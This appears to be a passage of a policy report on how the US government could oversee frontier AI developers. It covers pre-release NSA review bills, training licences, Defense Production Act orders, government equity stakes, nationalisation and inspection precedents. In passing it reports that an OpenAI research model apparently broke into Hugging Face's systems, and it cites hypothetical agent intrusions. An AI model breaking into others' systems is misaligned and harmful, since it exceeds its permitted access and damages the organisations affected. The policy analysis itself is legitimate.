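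House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The request is not binding, but from January 2027 the Democrats will be able to back it with subpoenas, though subpoenas work best when a committee already suspects something.

### The American AI Security Act

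On 10 November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced a bill that would make review before release compulsory. In Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Gottheimer had argued that a purely voluntary framework left AI as "the Wild West". Responsible companies would cooperate, he said, but nobody could count on all of them doing so. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the bill's procedure:

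1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered" models with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before a developer first releases a covered model, or deploys one it has substantially modified, it gives the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to assess whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It may take another 30 days.
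4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it may deploy the model.
5. If the government doesn't complete the review in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

A company that submitted a model on 1 March would get an answer by 31 March, or by 30 April with the extension. The government would gain the power to stop a release and would get much more information than it can demand now, but it would not gain the power to direct the company's other work.

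The fifth step protects companies from a slow agency, but it also makes the law's strength depend on the NSA's staffing. If the agency could handle only two reviews at once and companies submitted five models at the same time, three might be released before their reviews were finished. A president who didn't want to block a popular product could also let the deadline pass without any official having to sign an approval.

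American drug law once had a default similar to the one in Gottheimer's bill. A 1938 act let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, until the company withdrew it in March 1962. Later that year Congress reversed the default by requiring the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold. Under Gottheimer's bill, a reviewer at the NSA might not be able to restart the clock as Kelsey did.

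The bill's review also comes late, since it happens before release or deployment rather than during development. OpenAI's research model could probably have broken into Hugging Face before the company had any obligation to the NSA. The timing would still suit a promise to withhold dangerous weights, because a government can stop an open model just before its release. The voluntary framework excludes open models, and the bill would close that gap if Commerce's regulations covered them.

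The choice of the NSA is awkward for an agreement with China. Part of the agency's job is to break into foreign computer systems, so a model's hacking ability is useful to it as well as threatening. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept its word that a model was safe.

### What the midterms changed

Gottheimer's bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence, and there is no public sign that either had acted on it by early December. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. A similar bill expired this way after its sponsors proposed it about two weeks before the end of the previous Congress. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), that bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky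 models.

The next Congress should be friendlier. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto in a full Congress, they would need 31 more representatives and 11 more senators. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) concludes that Congress can "investigate, fund, delay, and decline" but probably can't enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature.

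He could conceivably sign. National Law Review says the administration has opposed binding safety mandates but suggests that the poor election result could make Republicans reconsider. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. The administration has also been tightening its voluntary system, and its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

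Democrats may also prefer a stronger bill than Gottheimer's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none of them would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block models with a ban on state rules (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The move away from such a ban makes Congress less likely to abolish the state reporting duties before replacing them.

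National Law Review rates bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety rules and chip export controls, as the most likely to pass. The next important federal AI law could well be a chip export control, which Beijing would resent and which would not help the United States keep a promise made in safety talks.

### Licensing of training

A licence to train a model would let the government refuse at the start or intervene halfway, whereas a licence to release one comes after training has finished. Officials would also hear about every large training run in advance. None of the leading bills quite requires a training licence. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the beginning of December, would require approval before release, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

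The FRONTIER Act comes closer to giving the government power over training. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the version introduced in the summer would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would be the first clear American power to halt a training run. The Secretary could suspend only runs they knew about, so the power depends on good reporting and inspection. According to the July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks and risk monitoring. These organisations might notice a danger before the company admitted it.

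Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat, would license the companies instead. Under her framework, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework is modeled on the oversight of national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It also requires union representatives on boards and bars AI companies from owning their own infrastructure, though an agreement with China would need neither provision.

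American companies need a federal licence to build or run a nuclear reactor, which is the nearest precedent for licensing AI training itself. But a dangerous training run is harder to define than a reactor. A rule based on computing power would need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defence requires it. In March 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. In February 2026, according to press reports, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms, before it instead designated the company a supply chain risk.

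A government could use this power to direct a developer to test a model for the Pentagon or build defensive software, but it is poorly suited to making a company stop. Officials might argue that the Act's power to allocate materials and facilities lets them take computing power away from a dangerous training run. That would be a novel use, and the company would probably sue. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, which makes them a weak basis for a long-term agreement.

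### Shares and ownership

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a 5% stake, and its executives suggested that other leading developers do the same. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, and the deal might have required an act of Congress (Ziady 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The aim was to share profits with the public. A 5% shareholder with no special rights can't stop the company from releasing a model, and it gets little more information than other investors.

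The US government already owns nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but the stake is passive and came without board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the government votes and board seats (The Decoder, *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*).

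Even a small stake can give a government a veto. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving jobs abroad. The golden share resembles the 1% stakes that Chinese state funds hold in subsidiaries of ByteDance and other companies, and is in some ways stronger. A golden share in OpenAI with a veto over model releases would let the government block a release without running the company.

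But a government that owns shares in a company gains when the company does. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that the Intel stake grew from about $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. With that much at risk, officials might be more reluctant to order a recall, and other countries would have reason to doubt the government's neutrality.

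Nationalisation would combine all three powers. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs can't be left in control of a weapon of mass destruction. Sam Altman has said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project", though he didn't think this likely on the current path (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). Adam Thierer opposes such control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control, always in the name of goals such as safety and jobs.

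Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize a developer outright. He argues that nationalisation begins with equity stakes, subsidies and export controls, and so has already begun. That definition is too broad for this report, because export controls like those on Fable 5 don't let the US government decide what a developer trains next.

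The United States has nationalised a whole industry before. In December 1917 Woodrow Wilson took over the railways under a wartime statute, and the government ran them until March 1920. Congress guaranteed the owners their pre-war earnings. Harry Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and he lost in court. A takeover of OpenAI would need statutory authority, and the Constitution would require compensation, perhaps of hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would also have to persuade the researchers to stay.

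Britain could act faster, because no court can strike down an act of Parliament. On one Saturday in April 2025, Parliament passed a law that let ministers order British Steel to keep its blast furnaces running, while the company's Chinese owner kept its shares. Parliament could pass a similar law for Google DeepMind's London laboratory, although much of the company's computing power is in other countries.

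### Objections to stronger powers

Apart from compensation, the main constitutional difficulty is free speech. American courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts, but are stricter about making them state opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make the social media company X report how it defined hate speech and misinformation. A confidential report that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers looks like plain fact, while a published essay on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to opinion. If the government blocked a release, a developer of open weights could also claim that it was preventing publication. Courts haven't settled whether model weights count as speech.

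A shortage of experts is a more immediate problem. Suppose, for illustration, that eight developers each submit four models a year. Those 32 reviews would keep between two and three teams busy all year at 30 days each, and more than five teams at 60 days each. Few officials can do this work, and Gottheimer doesn't think outside organisations can replace them, because those organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centres, which could help. But it concedes that adding another layer takes time, and a 30-day limit leaves little time for that.

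Congress could pay for more testers. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the amount the bill's co-author Jay Obernolte thinks it will need. Appropriators would still have to provide the money. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

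A president could also misuse the new powers. Trump already gets his way with companies when no statute gives him a say. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November, and the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues recount that Trump and Vice-President Vance then pressed the directors, and Huang had his job back within 11 days of resigning. A licensing law would give a president something more valuable to withhold. But it could also require published criteria and written reasons that a company could challenge in court, neither of which the present secret framework offers. The three strongest bills would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June letter and whose head the president can dismiss at will. An independent commission would be safer, though the Supreme Court has recently allowed Trump to remove members of several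 such bodies.

Many American politicians worry more about losing ground to China. Gottheimer says reviews would let the United States "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A short review should leave the United States ahead, since Chinese models are about six to nine months behind and a review would delay an American release by one or two months. The delays needn't add up, because a company can train its next model while the NSA tests the current one. Chinese developers who learn from American releases would have to wait too. Licensing of training, however, could slow development itself, because companies would have to pause before every large run.

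Companies might respond by moving abroad, which would be easier for a start-up with 50 researchers than for Google. A law covering any company that sells in the United States would still apply to them, just as the AI Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, but they could escape a law that covered only training done in the country. The United States would also keep some hold over companies that left, because developers need American chips. The Commerce Department's November rule on chip shipments exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore might need a licence for its own data centre.

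### Private firms that already accept inspection

Private companies own most American nuclear reactors and run them for profit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't tell them how to invest, but it keeps its own inspectors at every plant. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. No agency with the power to order a shutdown backs METR's staff at Anthropic.

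The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. That arrangement failed, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Commerce Department promotes American technology exports, so it would have the same conflict of interest if Congress made it the AI regulator.

An AI regulator that couldn't hire enough testers might come to rely on developers, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did.

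The chemical industry may be the best comparison for an international agreement on AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both the United States and China, lets international inspectors visit private plants that handle certain chemicals. A 1998 American law requires companies to admit the inspectors, and the government can get a search warrant if a company refuses. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception in an AI treaty could make most of the treaty ineffective if either government used it freely. Still, American companies have admitted foreign inspectors for more than two decades without coming under state control.

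### Whether control on the Chinese pattern would help

Tighter control makes a company less likely to defy its government, but it doesn't make the government more honest. In the invented example from the discussion of credibility, a government with a 10% chance of cheating and a 30% chance of losing control of its companies broke its promise 37% of the time. If a licensing law cut the risk of losing control to 10%, the total would fall to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. If nationalisation cut that risk to 2% but made secret cheating easier, raising the chance of cheating to 20%, the total would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 22%, which is slightly worse than under the licensing law.

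Nationalisation would probably make cheating easier to hide. A government laboratory can classify its test results, and an employee who leaks them may go to prison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses private reactors but has never had authority over the nuclear weapons plants that the Energy Department owns. The department largely regulated itself at one of these plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, until the FBI raided the site in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes. The contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty. An independent agency could therefore still expose wrongdoing at a state-owned plant, but it needed a raid by armed agents to get inside.

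There is still a case for more control. If a training run posed an immediate danger, a presidential order to stop it would be more useful than a court ruling that might take eight weeks. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would let the president stop the run without taking over the company, and a judge could review the order afterwards while the run remained stopped.

The secrecy that government control allows would be harder to fix. If OpenAI had been a government laboratory in July 2026, officials could have classified its logs and kept METR out, and Hugging Face might have been the only party free to speak publicly.
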